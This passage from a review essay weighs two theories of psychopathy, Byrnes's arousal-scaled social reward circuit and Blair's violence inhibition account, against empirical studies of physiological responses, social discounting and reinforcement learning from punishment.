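where A is arousal, F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and V is how good or bad the other person seems to feel. With A = 1, F = 1 and V = −2, the owner's distress costs the boy 2. With A = 0.25 it costs him 0.5, which is the reward fault in the toy example. The toy is still worth 1 to him, because on this hypothesis arousal does not scale the pleasure of owning things, or of eating when hungry.

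In a follow-up essay, *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides the output of this circuit into four kinds of reward.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: their happiness is pleasant and their suffering unpleasant | Approval reward: their good opinion is pleasant and their disapproval unpleasant |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering is pleasant and their happiness unpleasant | Provocation reward: picking a fight with them is pleasant |

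Approval reward can come from the same circuit that makes other people's welfare rewarding. Byrnes expects this circuit to react most strongly when somebody makes eye contact or walks up and says hello. At those moments, that person is nearly always thinking about whoever they are greeting. A child therefore learns to want people to feel good about him, as well as wanting them to feel good.

Byrnes suggests that constitutionally low arousal is the root of psychopathy, or at least of what he considers its central type. He thinks other people are diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder mainly because of anger. Since arousal (A) multiplies both sympathy reward and approval reward, low arousal weakens both but leaves hunger at full strength.

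This works only if arousal multiplies social rewards and not much else. But in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes also raises the possibility that arousal makes all good things seem better and all bad things seem worse, which he finds more elegant. Low arousal would then amount to low overall outcome sensitivity (ρ), which would reduce the effect of the toy as much as that of the crying and make choices look erratic. It would not produce someone who keenly pursues his own interests and ignores everyone else's.

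### Cruelty and dominance

Under the formula, when a typical person watches an enemy suffer, F is −1, V is −2 and the reward is +2. At A = 0.25 the reward is only +0.5, so low arousal should make people less spiteful as well as less kind. It can therefore explain indifference to suffering but not a special enjoyment of it.

Dominance raises a similar problem. Byrnes attributes the pursuit of admiration to approval reward, and the pursuit of dominance to a separate "drive to feel feared", which makes other people's fear and submission rewarding. He has suggested that this drive may be strong in some people with psychopathy even though they hardly care about admiration. But his sketch of the drive also combines it with arousal, so low arousal would weaken the wish to be feared along with sympathy. To explain a strong drive despite low arousal, Byrnes would have to exempt it from arousal or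 assume that it starts out unusually powerful. The second option adds another difference in the reward function to the one he began with.

On Blair's account, people with psychopathy find their victims' distress less aversive, and need not enjoy power more than anyone else. Suppose that bullying a classmate brings status worth 1, and that the victim's distress is worth −2 to a typical boy. He rarely bullies. A boy for whom the distress is worth only −0.5 gains overall, so he has a reason to bully. He should lose interest once bullying stops bringing status, whereas a boy with a strong drive to be feared should go on frightening people even when he gets nothing else from it.

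| Response to | Weak violence inhibition | Low arousal |
|---|---|---|
| A friend's distress | weaker | weaker |
| A friend's happiness | normal | weaker |
| Approval | normal | weaker |
| An enemy's suffering | less unpleasant | less enjoyable |
| Being feared | normal, at a lower cost | weaker, unless the drive is an exception |
| Threats and loud noises | normal | weaker |
| Food and money | normal | normal |

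A weak response to a friend's distress is the best-known finding about psychopathy, but both hypotheses predict it, so it cannot separate them.

### Bodily responses to distress

Blair and colleagues (1997), in *The psychopathic individual*, compared 18 prisoners with psychopathy and 18 without. The men looked at slides of people in distress, threatening slides and neutral ones while the researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes the skin sweat slightly. The men with psychopathy responded less to the distress slides, but the groups did not differ on the threatening or neutral slides. Blair's account predicts this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with generally low arousal.

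Other prison studies support low arousal as an explanation, because they found weaker responses even when no one else's distress was involved. According to the review of earlier work in *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task*, offenders with psychopathy have smaller skin conductance responses while they wait for an electric shock or a loud noise, and in some studies also when it arrives.

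It is also unclear whether weak responses to distress are specific to psychopathy. *Reliability and Construct Validity of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised* cites a study in which prisoners responded less than controls to other people's pain, regardless of their level of psychopathic traits. Prison, or the lives that lead there, could dull the response. But in the paper's own sample of Swedish adults without criminal records, people who scored higher on coldheartedness, which is only one component of psychopathy, had smaller skin conductance responses to others' pain and rated it as less unpleasant to watch.

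Two further studies disagree. *Diagnosing callous-unemotional personality traits by heart rate orienting responses to images* found that the heart slowed less at distressing pictures in people with more callous-unemotional traits. Only the less callous group reacted more to distressing pictures than to neutral ones. Because a slowing heart is a sign of orienting, this may be a difference in attention rather than in displeasure. *As Far as the Eye Can See* measured pupil size. Negative material widened people's pupils, but the interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy made no difference, whether participants saw pictures or faces or heard sounds. This null result is more of a problem for Byrnes than for Blair. Byrnes points out that the pupil follows arousal from second to second and that skin conductance is slower, so a pupil study should be a good place to find his effect.

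Many recent studies use the triarchic model, which divides psychopathy into boldness (social dominance and fearlessness), meanness (callousness and exploiting others) and disinhibition (poor impulse control). *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task* tested 1,082 children aged nine and ten with a noise stressor. Parents rated children whose skin conductance reacted little as bolder, but not meaner. If low arousal made children callous, the least reactive children should also have been rated meaner. Byrnes could reply that his multiplier is the jump in arousal on noticing a person, and that a child might react weakly to noise but normally to faces. That is possible, but generally low arousal would then no longer explain the lack of sympathy.

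### Startle and the difference between boldness and meanness

Skin conductance rises with both pleasant excitement and distress, so it is a poor guide to whether r is negative. The startle reflex is a better guide. People blink at a sudden loud noise, and they normally blink harder while looking at an unpleasant picture, so the increase gives some indication of how unpleasant they find it.

*Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* (Buckels, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reported a smaller increase in startle in people with more psychopathic or sadistic traits, including callousness. *Deficient aversive-potentiated startle and the triarchic model of psychopathy* (2016) had linked the smaller increase to boldness but not to meanness. A newer experiment, reported in *Emotional and attentional anomalies underlying triarchic psychopathic traits* (Ting-Fang Soong and colleagues,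 BMC Psychology, 2026), found nearly the reverse. *Brainwaves reveal two different biological roots for psychopathic behavior* (Petrova, 2026) describes the experiment's method and results.

115 healthy adults without criminal records looked at pictures on a phone, including injured people and cute animals. They sometimes heard a burst of noise 50, 700 or 4,500 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The phone's camera measured their blinks while electrodes recorded their brain activity. People who scored high on meanness reported less empathy and blinked less hard than others at the 4,500-millisecond noise when the picture was negative. In bolder people, mostly men, a brainwave related to attention was unusually large at 700 milliseconds while they looked at negative pictures, as if the pictures had absorbed them. Disinhibition was not related to either measure.

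If the results are taken at face value, meanness involves a reward fault and boldness an unusual allocation of attention. The group average for "psychopathy" would then mix the two, as in the groups of boys with different faults. But the evidence is thin. With three traits, three delays, several kinds of picture and two sexes, there are many ways for a pattern to appear by chance in a sample of 115. The pictures may explain part of the conflict with the 2016 study, since a threat to the viewer and an injury to someone else can both strengthen a blink. According to Petrova, the new experiment had no pictures of extreme, direct threat. Boldness may reduce the fear of being hurt, while meanness may reduce the dislike of seeing others hurt. The results for children and noise, and for coldhearted Swedish participants and pain, are consistent with this.

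None of these measures depends on choices, but they still do not isolate the innate part of reward. An adult who sees a slide of a crying child has met real distress many times before, and what he learned from it affects his response. A man who grew up around violence may have got used to other people's distress. Byrnes suggests in *Social drives 1* that because sympathy hurts, it gives people a reason to look away, to see the victim as an enemy, or to convince themselves that the victim is fine. A person with a strong innate reaction might therefore learn habits that weaken his measured response.

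### Laughter and approval

Blair's mechanism reacts to distress, so responses to other people's joy can help test whether the deficit is broader. In *Reduced Laughter Contagion in Boys at Risk for Psychopathy*, O'Nions, Lima and colleagues (2017) played recordings of laughter to 62 boys aged 11 to 16 with disruptive behaviour and 30 boys without it. Boys with both disruptive behaviour and high callous-unemotional traits felt less urge to join in than boys without disruptive behaviour. Their anterior insula, a brain region involved in sharing other people's feelings, also responded less.

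Byrnes's circuit predicts this result, because low arousal should weaken responses to happiness and misery alike. The violence inhibition account does not. But the result doesn't require low arousal, because if the echo of another person's feelings is faint, V is close to zero and the reward is small at any level of arousal. The result also doesn't show that the difference is innate, since an 11-year-old boy whom other children have avoided for years has had less reason to associate laughter with having fun.

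Questionnaires do not support Byrnes's boldest prediction, that people with psychopathy care little for approval. Mahadevan and Jordan (2025), in *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, asked two samples of American adults (281 and 310 people) how much they wanted status (respect and admiration) and inclusion (being liked and accepted). People with more psychopathic traits wanted more status, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.29. They also wanted slightly more inclusion (0.19 and 0.11), though the second correlation was not reliable and both correlations with inclusion disappeared after controlling for the desire for status. Of the three triarchic traits, boldness had the clearest pattern. Bolder people wanted more status and, after controlling for that desire, less inclusion.

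Byrnes could answer in two ways. First, people may seek admiration as a means to money or sex without enjoying it for its own sake, and agreeing that "Having the respect of others is essential to me" does not distinguish the two motives. Second, he is describing an uncommon type of person, and samples of this size would include few of them. His own theory provides a third answer. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he suggests that some people have too little arousal to react to a face across the room, but still react to eye contact. Such people would learn to crave admiration more than they learn compassion. He calls this a weak prediction that he has not checked. It fits the questionnaires better than his claim that approval reward is almost absent, but because the hypothesis allows for both outcomes, neither would support it much.

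### Questionnaires about enjoying kindness and cruelty

In the first of two studies in *Inverted Social Reward*, Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014) gave 505 adults, mostly Americans, a 28-item psychopathy questionnaire modelled on the PCL-R and a 23-item questionnaire about what they enjoy socially, with items such as "I enjoy embarrassing others" and "I enjoy treating others fairly". The total psychopathy score correlated at 0.70 with enjoying cruelty and at −0.45 with enjoying kindness. Foulkes and colleagues call this pattern inverted because it involves enjoying cruelty rather than kindness.

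The second study repeated the questionnaires with 110 men in London, mostly students. The correlation between psychopathic traits and enjoying cruelty was 0.58. The correlation with enjoying kindness shrank to −0.19 and was no longer statistically significant, although the correlation for the affective traits alone (−0.26) remained significant.

"Inverted" overstates these results. A negative correlation means that people with more psychopathic traits enjoy kindness less than others do. They may still enjoy it, and may still prefer it to cruelty. The figure of 0.70 also partly reflects overlap between the questionnaires, since the psychopathy questionnaire covers callous treatment of others and the other covers enjoyment of it. Someone who admits to the first will often admit to the second.

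Still, the link with cruelty is large and appeared in both samples, and it is a problem for both hypotheses. A missing brake can explain why people aren't distressed by their own cruelty, but not why they enjoy it, and low arousal should make them enjoy it less. Buckels and colleagues found in two experiments that people with stronger sadistic tendencies startled less at noises in general, so the people who most enjoy cruelty seem to react less strongly. Foulkes and colleagues mention that the pleasure may come from power over the victim rather than from the victim's pain. That resembles the drive to feel feared, but low arousal would then have to leave this drive unaffected.

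Foulkes and colleagues also tried to measure social reward without asking participants about it. The London participants pressed a key as fast as they could for points, which came with a pound sign in one task and Facebook's "Like" thumb in the other. Among the 102 men with usable data, psychopathic traits had no reliable relation to speed in either task. Those with stronger interpersonal traits, such as manipulativeness, were faster for Likes relative to pounds (correlations of 0.27 and 0.30), while affective traits were unrelated to this difference. Again there is no sign of indifference to approval. But the points were worth no money and no real person gave approval, so the tasks measured reactions to two symbols whose meaning the participants had learned.

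An adult's answer to "I enjoy treating others fairly" likewise reports a learned value. He has treated people fairly many times and remembers how it went. If those people cheated him, he may not enjoy it much even if his reward function is typical. His answer is still some evidence about his innate drives. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that a learned desire lasts only if it keeps predicting reward, so tastes that persist for decades should roughly match the innate drives. But this assumes that people keep testing their tastes, and a man who decided at 15 that kindness is for fools has had few chances since to find out that he likes it.

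### Effort and money for other people

Choices are harder to fake than answers, particularly when they require effort. In *Prosocial apathy for helping others when effort is required* (Lockwood, Hamonet and colleagues, 2017), people chose between resting for a small reward and squeezing a handle hard for a larger one. The reward went to them in some trials and to another person in others. Most people were less willing to work hard for someone else, and squeezed less hard even when they had chosen to. The people least willing to work for others had higher levels of psychopathic traits, though within the normal range.

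The comparison with trials for oneself controls for general laziness and for much of the effect of a person's taste for money. The remaining difference reflects how much less he values a reward when somebody else receives it, which is a measure of value and not of an innate signal. The other person was not in distress, so a low score has little bearing on Blair's account. A low score could reflect weak sympathy reward, weak approval reward, or the belief that strangers don't return favours.

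Research on social discounting measures how generosity declines with social distance. Participants list people by closeness, from the dearest person (N = 1) to a mere acquaintance (N = 100), then choose between money for themselves and money for someone on the list. The amount they will give up for person N usually follows a hyperbola,

v = V₀/(1 + kN)

where V₀ is the starting amount and k is how steeply generosity falls. (V₀ has nothing to do with the V in Byrnes's circuit.)

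*Severity of Psychopathy in a Community-Recruited Sample* compared 278 people with high psychopathy scores with 427 controls. Mean log k was −1.03 in the high group and −2.72 among controls. With the study's fitted V₀ of about 86, a typical control would give up 81 for the closest person and 52 for the tenth closest, while a typical person in the high group would give up 64 and 19. In a stricter analysis with 627 participants, the groups differed by about one standard deviation in log k. Meanness accounted for the association, and boldness and disinhibition had no predictive value once meanness was in the model.

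This difference is one of the larger ones in the literature, and it concerns the relevant trait. It is less clear that the difference reflects how steeply concern falls off. The group comparison used the same V₀ for everyone, so any difference had to appear in k, even if people in the high group cared less about everyone on the list. The same rank may also reflect different degrees of closeness. Someone with few close relationships may hardly know the tenth person on his list, and a typical person wouldn't give much to a near-stranger either.

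The study also shows that such preferences may matter little for behaviour. People with steeper discounting reported more antisocial acts, with a correlation of 0.37. But discounting accounted for only about 4% of the high group's greater antisocial behaviour, and it explained nothing reliable when the analysis used psychopathy scores instead of groups. If discounting measures concern for others at all, most of the harm must come from something else, or from differences in a kind of concern that choices about money don't measure, such as the response to someone crying.

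### Responses to money and drugs

Both hypotheses assume that non-social rewards work normally in psychopathy. *Mesolimbic dopamine reward system hypersensitivity in individuals with psychopathic traits* (Buckholtz, Treadway and colleagues, 2010) suggests that these rewards may even have a stronger effect than normal. The researchers gave amphetamine to volunteers from the general population and measured how much dopamine it released in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to motivation. Volunteers with more impulsive and antisocial traits released more dopamine, and the same region was also more active while they waited for a chance to win money.

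This is evidence against the version of Byrnes's hypothesis in which low arousal dulls everything. But the association was with impulsive and antisocial traits, so it is weak evidence about people who are mainly callous. It also doesn't show that money is innately more rewarding for them. Money is a learned reward, and activity during the wait reflects what a person expects, which is a value rather than a reward. The amphetamine result avoids that problem, but amphetamine acts directly on dopamine cells, bypassing the process that normally turns an event into a reward. Foulkes and colleagues found no link between psychopathic traits and speed in their money task, though their participants had no money to win.

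A strong desire for gain could produce the same behavior as indifference to others. Suppose a boy minds the owner's distress as much as anyone (−2) but values the toy at 2.5 instead of 1. Q is 0.5, and he takes the toy 73% of the time, the same rate as the indifferent boy, who hardly minds the distress. The broken toy that nobody wants distinguishes these two boys, although it did not distinguish the four faults in the previous section. With nothing to gain, the greedy boy takes it 2% of the time, like a typical boy, and the indifferent boy takes it 27% of the time. Experiments on psychopathy should therefore include harm that brings no profit. Foulkes and colleagues report enjoyment of cruelty, which suggests that some people with these traits would cause such harm.

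### Evidence from infancy

The best evidence for an innate difference would be how a person reacts to distress before learning anything about it. *Newborn's response to the cry of another infant* (Simner, 1971) found that newborns cried more when they heard another newborn crying than when they heard an artificial sound of the same loudness. Crying thus seems to affect babies almost from birth, as Blair's and Byrnes's accounts both require. The experiment does not show whether the babies who reacted least grew up to be callous.

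Bedford, Pickles and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced Face Preference in Infancy*, recorded whether about 200 five-week-old babies preferred to follow a moving face or a red ball with their eyes. Babies with a weaker preference for the face had more callous-unemotional traits at two and a half, according to their mothers. Babies have had little time to learn by five weeks, so this is some of the most direct evidence that the difference starts early. But a preference for looking at faces doesn't show how much a baby minds other people's distress. In Byrnes's scheme, faces activate the inborn detectors that feed the social circuit, so a baby who looks at them less could have a typical reward function that receives too little input.

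The outcome was also a parent's rating of a toddler. Sanz-García and colleagues estimated a prevalence of 1.2% with the PCL-R, and at that rate a group of 200 babies would contain two or three future adults with psychopathy. A study that tested infants' reactions to crying and then waited for the adult diagnosis would need several thousand infants.

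## Impaired learning from punishment and reversal

The slow learner in the toy example minds other children's distress as much as anyone but takes too long to learn from it. Pauli and Lockwood note that poor learning from punishment has long been central to theories of psychopathy.

Most experiments on learning from punishment penalize participants with lost points, lost money or electric shocks, so they show how people learn from what happens to themselves. If someone with psychopathy learned slowly from every kind of punishment, he should keep damaging his own interests as well as other people's.

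### Passive avoidance

In a passive avoidance task, participants learn to withhold a response that brings punishment. Blair, Mitchell and colleagues (2004), in *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy*, gave such a task to 19 people with psychopathy and 21 without, classified by the PCL-R. Eight numbers appeared one at a time, ten times each. Responding to four of them won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and responding to the other four lost the same amounts. Participants did not know at first which numbers lost points and had to find out by responding.

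The people with psychopathy responded more often to the numbers that lost points. The size of the rewards affected their responses, but they avoided the numbers with large losses no better than those with small ones. Neither low sensitivity to punishment nor a low learning rate explains this pattern well. Under the learning rule, both shrink the loss that a person comes to expect from a response, but the expected loss still grows with the number of points at stake. For example, someone who minds losses a quarter as much as other people should avoid the 2,000-point number about as well as they would avoid a 500-point one, and still better than he avoids the 700-point number. He would respond equally often to both only if his sensitivity or learning rate were close to zero, and then he would hardly learn to avoid any of the numbers. He may instead sort the numbers into good and bad and forget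 the amounts. The size of the loss may also have had a weak effect that ten presentations of each number were too few to reveal.

De Brito, Viding and colleagues (2013), in *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, used the same task with three groups of men: 17 violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy, 28 with the disorder but without psychopathy, and 21 men with no criminal record. The size of the punishment made no reliable difference in any group. If men without psychopathy also avoid the 2,000-point number no better than the 1-point number, a flat response is not a sign of psychopathy.

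The offenders tended to make more punished responses than the other men, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Contrary to De Brito and colleagues' prediction, the offenders with psychopathy did no worse than those without it. With groups of 17 and 28, however, a difference must be about 0.9 standard deviations for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so this study could easily have missed a moderate effect of psychopathy.

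The effect of reward size was also not well supported. The offenders with psychopathy missed the 1-point reward less often than the 700-point and 2,000-point rewards, the opposite of what we would expect if they were keen on large rewards.

Poor memory could also explain poor scores. A participant has to remember what happens when he responds to each of eight numbers. If he forgets that a number lost him points, he will respond to it again, even if he minded the loss. When De Brito and colleagues asked the men to repeat strings of digits backwards, the offenders with psychopathy scored 4.7 on average and the non-offenders 7.3.

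An older experiment suggests that low sensitivity and slow learning are both incomplete explanations. In *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, prisoners with psychopathy made more errors than other prisoners when they could both win and lose money, but did just as well when their only goal was to avoid losing it. Either problem should have caused more errors in both versions, so the errors may depend on what holds a person's attention.

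### Reversal learning

A reversal task tests whether people can give up something they have learned. In the typical version described in *The role of serotonin 1B in the representation of outcomes*, participants see pairs of stimuli, where choosing one wins, say, 100 points and choosing the other loses 100. Once they have learned which to choose, the outcomes swap.

In 2006 Budhani and colleagues gave offenders a task of this kind. Those with psychopathy learned the original pairs normally but made more errors than other offenders after the swap. According to De Brito and colleagues, this happened both when feedback was always accurate and when it was accurate 80% of the time.

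Normal learning before the swap doesn't rule out a low learning rate. Suppose people start with no expectations about a symbol, which wins a point ten times and then loses a point every time. The table shows what four invented people would learn from this.

| Person | Value after ten wins | Losses needed before the value turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (α = 0.2) | 0.89 | 3 |
| Learns slowly (α = 0.05) | 0.40 | 7 |
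| Losses count for a quarter (α = 0.2) | 0.89 | 7 |
| Averages the last 20 outcomes | 1.00 | 11 |

If people reliably choose whatever has a positive value (a very large β), all four perform equally well before the swap, because a single win makes the value positive. After the swap, the slow learner and the person who minds losses less both need seven losses to stop choosing the symbol, so either fault could explain the reversal deficit. With a lower β, the slow learner would also do worse before the swap, because a value of 0.40 influences his choices less than 0.89 would. Normal early learning is therefore evidence against a generally low learning rate only if people choose somewhat erratically.

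The last person in the table follows a simple version of a model by Moul and colleagues (2021), which Pauli and Lockwood describe. The model has no learning rate. Instead, the person expects the average of the last n outcomes, where n is the width of his learning window. Moul and colleagues simulated the task from Budhani's experiment and linked callous-unemotional traits to a wider window. The idea explains the pattern because old wins do no harm before the swap but get in the way afterwards. But Pauli and Lockwood note that a wide window could reflect a lower learning rate, slower forgetting or less consistent choices, and the model can't distinguish between these. Reproducing a pattern in a simulation also doesn't show that people produce it in the same way.

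De Brito and colleagues repeated the reversal task with their three groups. A pair counted as learned after eight correct choices in a row. The groups learned the original pairs about equally well. When the correct choice swapped in the pair with 80% accurate feedback, the non-offenders made 4.3 errors on average, the offenders with psychopathy 8.1 and the offenders without psychopathy 10.5. Only the offenders without psychopathy differed reliably from the non-offenders, and the two offender groups did not differ reliably from each other. With fully accurate feedback, the groups did not differ after the swap.

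These results suggest that poor reversal is associated with a violent, antisocial life rather than with psychopathy in particular. Exclusions also weaken the comparison with non-offenders. De Brito and colleagues excluded three men, all non-offenders, because they never learned the 80% pair and so had nothing to reverse. The researchers also excluded seven men with extreme scores, three of them non-offenders, so the comparison group lost six of its 21 members.

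Early learning is not always normal either. In *Neural correlates of error-related learning deficits in individuals with psychopathy* (2009), 13 people with psychopathy and 18 healthy controls learned which responses earned good feedback, with the response predicting the feedback 50%, 80% or 100% of the time. The people with psychopathy learned less and were less accurate, even though the task did not require reversal learning. Because the controls were healthy people rather than other offenders, the difference may have little to do with psychopathy itself.

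### Learning rates in students

Counting errors cannot show which parameter differs, so researchers have begun to fit models to individual choices. In *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019) used a questionnaire to screen 411 Japanese university students and selected 21 who scored high on callousness and manipulativeness and 22 who scored low. They excluded very anxious students because earlier studies had often found learning deficits only in people with psychopathy and low anxiety.

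The task had the same four conditions as the one Richter and colleagues used, with people acting or holding still to win money or avoid losing it. Each of four pictures appeared 60 times, 10 yen was at stake each time, and the correct response paid off 80% of the time. The prediction error in the model was

δ = ρr − Q

where r is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for neither, and ρ is outcome sensitivity. The model that fitted best had one ρ, a bias towards acting, a tendency for expected rewards to encourage action and expected losses to discourage it, and four learning rates. The learning rates covered wins, missed wins, losses and avoided losses.

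An avoided loss produces a positive prediction error. Suppose a student has lost money on a picture and now expects an outcome of −0.5. If he loses nothing, the outcome is 0.5 better than he expected. Students with high scores adjusted their expectations by about 33% of each such error, and students with low scores by about 49%. In this example, the expectation would rise to −0.34 in the first group and −0.25 in the second.

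The students with high scores learned from actual losses at about the same rate as the other group (0.16 against 0.15), but were slower to learn what was safe. Pauli and Lockwood nevertheless read the result as a sign of impaired learning from punishment. A boy who learned like these students would learn as fast as other children that taking toys makes others cry, but would be slow to notice that asking for them works. The two groups made about the same number of errors, so the difference in learning rates had no detectable effect on how well they did.

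Oba and colleagues found no group difference in ρ and concluded from this that students with high scores were as motivated as others to avoid bad outcomes. However, their preferred model used the same ρ for wins and losses, so it could not describe someone who cares about winning money but is indifferent to losing it. The shared ρ did not cause the lower learning rate for avoided losses, which remained when they gave wins and losses separate ρ values.

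Their second experiment gave the same task to 55 students with the full range of scores. Callousness and manipulativeness had almost no overall relation to learning from avoided losses (a correlation of −0.06). A relation appeared only in students low on impulsive traits, and it was barely significant (p = 0.047). Among anxious students, higher scores went with faster learning from actual losses, the opposite of what the usual theory predicts. Oba and colleagues tested 21 such combinations of traits across their parameters and found three with p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about one. Their paper also reports the same four average error rates, to three decimal places, for both experiments, presumably because of a copying mistake.

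A later experiment on risky choices, *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences*, partly replicated the finding. People with more psychopathic traits and less anxiety learned more slowly from avoided losses. The paper describes this result as preliminary and notes that its sample may have been too small to study psychopathy.

In another early modelling study, *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* (Brazil, Hunt and colleagues, 2013), women chose between two rectangles using the rectangles' past rewards and a partner's advice. Fearless and stress-resistant women relied less on past rewards. Oba and colleagues' summary also reports this negative relation, but Pauli and Lockwood's review reports a positive one.

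### Learning to benefit other people

Participants in all these experiments could gain or lose only for themselves. Cutler, Wittmann and colleagues (2021), in *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning*, used a more social outcome by letting people earn money for a stranger. Each participant waved to another person around a door, both wearing gloves to hide their identities. The participant then learned which abstract symbols were likely to earn points. In three separate conditions, the points became money for the participant, money for the other person, or nothing for anyone. The other person would not know who had earned the money, so participants had no reputation to protect.

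The sample included 75 adults aged 18 to 36 and 77 aged 60 to 80. Older people with stronger affective and interpersonal psychopathic traits learned more slowly for the stranger (a correlation of −0.33). The correlation in younger people was positive (0.21) but not reliable, and it differed clearly from the one in older people. Slow learning on other people's behalf is unlikely to be central to psychopathy if it appears only after 60. The participants also had ordinary levels of these traits, and nobody was punished or distressed.

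It is also hard to distinguish slow learning from indifference in this task. The model coded every reward as 1 and used a single β, so if a woman valued the stranger's points less than her own, the model could represent this only as a lower learning rate for the stranger.

Cutler and colleagues compared four models, and the one with three learning rates and one β fitted best. Another let both the learning rate and β differ by recipient. None kept one learning rate and let only β or sensitivity differ, which is the model that indifference would predict. Parameter recovery worked well, but the simulated participants all valued a stranger's points at 1. Each block also had only 16 trials, which makes learning rate and sensitivity harder to separate.

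### Prediction errors in the brain

Brain imaging might help if it could show the prediction error directly. Pauli and Lockwood describe an experiment by White and colleagues (2013) that compared healthy 10- to 18-year-olds with others who had conduct disorder or a milder disruptive disorder. While in a scanner, the participants looked at pictures of animals. Pressing a button for some animals usually brought a reward, and for others a punishment.

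The researchers used the learning rule to calculate what each participant should expect on every trial, then looked for brain activity that tracked these expectations. When participants decided to press, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in judging value, tracked expected value less closely in the disruptive group than in healthy participants. The disruptive group's activity in the caudate, part of the striatum, tracked reward prediction errors less closely than healthy participants' did, but punishment prediction errors more closely. Their brains clearly registered punishments, and the difficulty seems to lie in using what they had learned and in responding to rewards.

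White and colleagues modeled every participant with the same fixed learning rate, which limits what the comparison can show. If a girl learns at a rate of 0.1 and the model assumes 0.3, the model's estimates of her expectations will be wrong, and her brain activity may match them poorly even if it follows her actual expectations perfectly. A weak match may therefore reflect a different learning rate rather than a problem in how the brain represents value. The groups also differed in diagnosis, not specifically in callous-unemotional traits.

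A 2017 study led by Inti Brazil, also described by Pauli and Lockwood, used a more obvious threat. Young people whom the police had arrested before the age of 12 saw men's faces that sometimes came with an electric shock, and the chance of a shock kept changing. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in learning about threats, was correlated with their uncertainty about which faces were dangerous, and the correlation was stronger in participants with more callous-unemotional traits. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the amygdala simply doesn't respond to threats, though it shows only that these young people process uncertainty differently.

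### Whether punishment hurts less or teaches less

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to measure how bad a punishment feels separately from the choices they want to explain. In *Diminished pain sensitivity mediates the relationship between psychopathic traits and reduced learning*, Atanassova, Mathys and colleagues (2024) measured both pain sensitivity and learning in a community sample of 111 people. Those with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to pain and differed in how they learned from painful outcomes. In the statistical model, as pain tolerance increased, psychopathic traits went with a faster return to the associations people had started with.

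This is some of the best evidence that people with psychopathic traits learn less from punishment because it hurts them less, but the measurements were taken on one occasion, so they cannot establish causation. Results from other pain tests also conflict with it, and in at least one sample of students, psychopathic traits were associated with lower pain tolerance.

PsyPost's *People with psychopathic traits fail to learn from painful outcomes* reports that the researchers call the learning difference "belief resetting", because people drift back to what they first expected even after a painful result. This is different from a low learning rate. Suppose a shock is worth −2, the learning rate α is 0.2, and after every trial a man's expectation slips 10% of the way back to zero. His expectation levels off at about −1.29, however many shocks he gets. A man who doesn't reset, but for whom the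 shock is worth only −1.29, would end up at the same level. The final level of learning therefore reliably indicates sensitivity only if people don't forget. If forgetting depends on time, a break in the experiment could distinguish the two men, because the expectation of the one who resets would fade during the break.

Members of the same research group later used a different solution in a study of 108 adults, which Dolan (2025) reports in *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning*. Participants repeatedly chose between staying with a familiar option and trying others. In one condition they won or lost money, and in the other they received rewards tailored to them or calibrated painful shocks. If calibration makes the shocks equally painful for everyone, differences in learning can't be due to differences in pain.

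People with stronger affective traits, such as callousness, still learned less from the shocks and showed weaker brain responses to them, but they learned more than others from the personal rewards. Because the shocks were calibrated to be equally painful, this points towards a learning fault specific to punishment. But two people who rate a shock as equally painful can differ in how much they want to avoid the next one, so the calibration may not have removed all of the difference in sensitivity. The weaker brain responses would also fit this explanation.

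The researchers analysed the choices with a Hierarchical Gaussian Filter, a model in which people learn on two levels. On the lower level they estimate what each option will bring, and on the higher level they estimate volatility, or how quickly the options are changing. The learning rate therefore varies with estimated volatility. Someone who thinks the options are changing quickly should give more weight to the latest outcome, because older ones may be out of date.

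In this study, people with more antisocial traits thought the environment was less stable than it was. Dolan suggests that they learn badly because this belief makes feedback seem less meaningful. In the model, however, a belief in rapid change usually makes a person learn faster from each outcome and forget earlier ones sooner. This resembles a short learning window, whereas Moul and colleagues linked callous-unemotional traits to a long one. The two results concern different traits and could both be right, but they would imply nearly opposite treatments. An exaggerated belief in change is a fault in the world model, even though it shows up as unusual learning.

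In *Aggressive and psychopathic traits*, Buades-Rotger, Smeijers and colleagues gave 256 healthy young people a virtual shooting task and used a hierarchical model to study how they came to expect hostility. Those with more aggressive and psychopathic traits developed stable but imprecise expectations. It is hard to say whether this agrees with the other descriptions (a wide window, frequent resetting or a belief in rapid change), because each model divides learning into different parts.

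Someone may also feel a punishment fully and be able to learn quickly, yet fail to notice which of his actions caused it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, concluded that this failure, rather than insensitivity to the punishment itself, explained why some rats kept making a punished response. *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* reached the same conclusion about people playing a computer game. Those who kept making the punished response did not differ from the rest on questionnaires about impulsivity, sensitivity to punishment or personality. Neither experiment examined psychopathy, but both show that a faulty world model can lead people and animals to keep doing what gets them punished, so a test of psychopathy should ask participants what they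 think caused their losses.

### Detecting a threat and feeling afraid

A popular explanation of psychopathy is that people who have it feel little fear. Fear includes several responses that can occur separately. A man waiting for a shock may know that it is coming, his body may react before it arrives, and he may feel afraid. Rothemund et al. (2012) describe a later version of Blair's theory in which people with psychopathy should be able to learn which signals predict a shock, but the signals should produce little emotional activation.

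The weak skin conductance responses of offenders waiting for a shock fit this account. They suggest that the automatic response to a threat is weak, but they don't show that these men feel less afraid, because skin conductance doesn't measure conscious feeling. A man who tells an interviewer that nothing frightens him may still have a normal automatic response.

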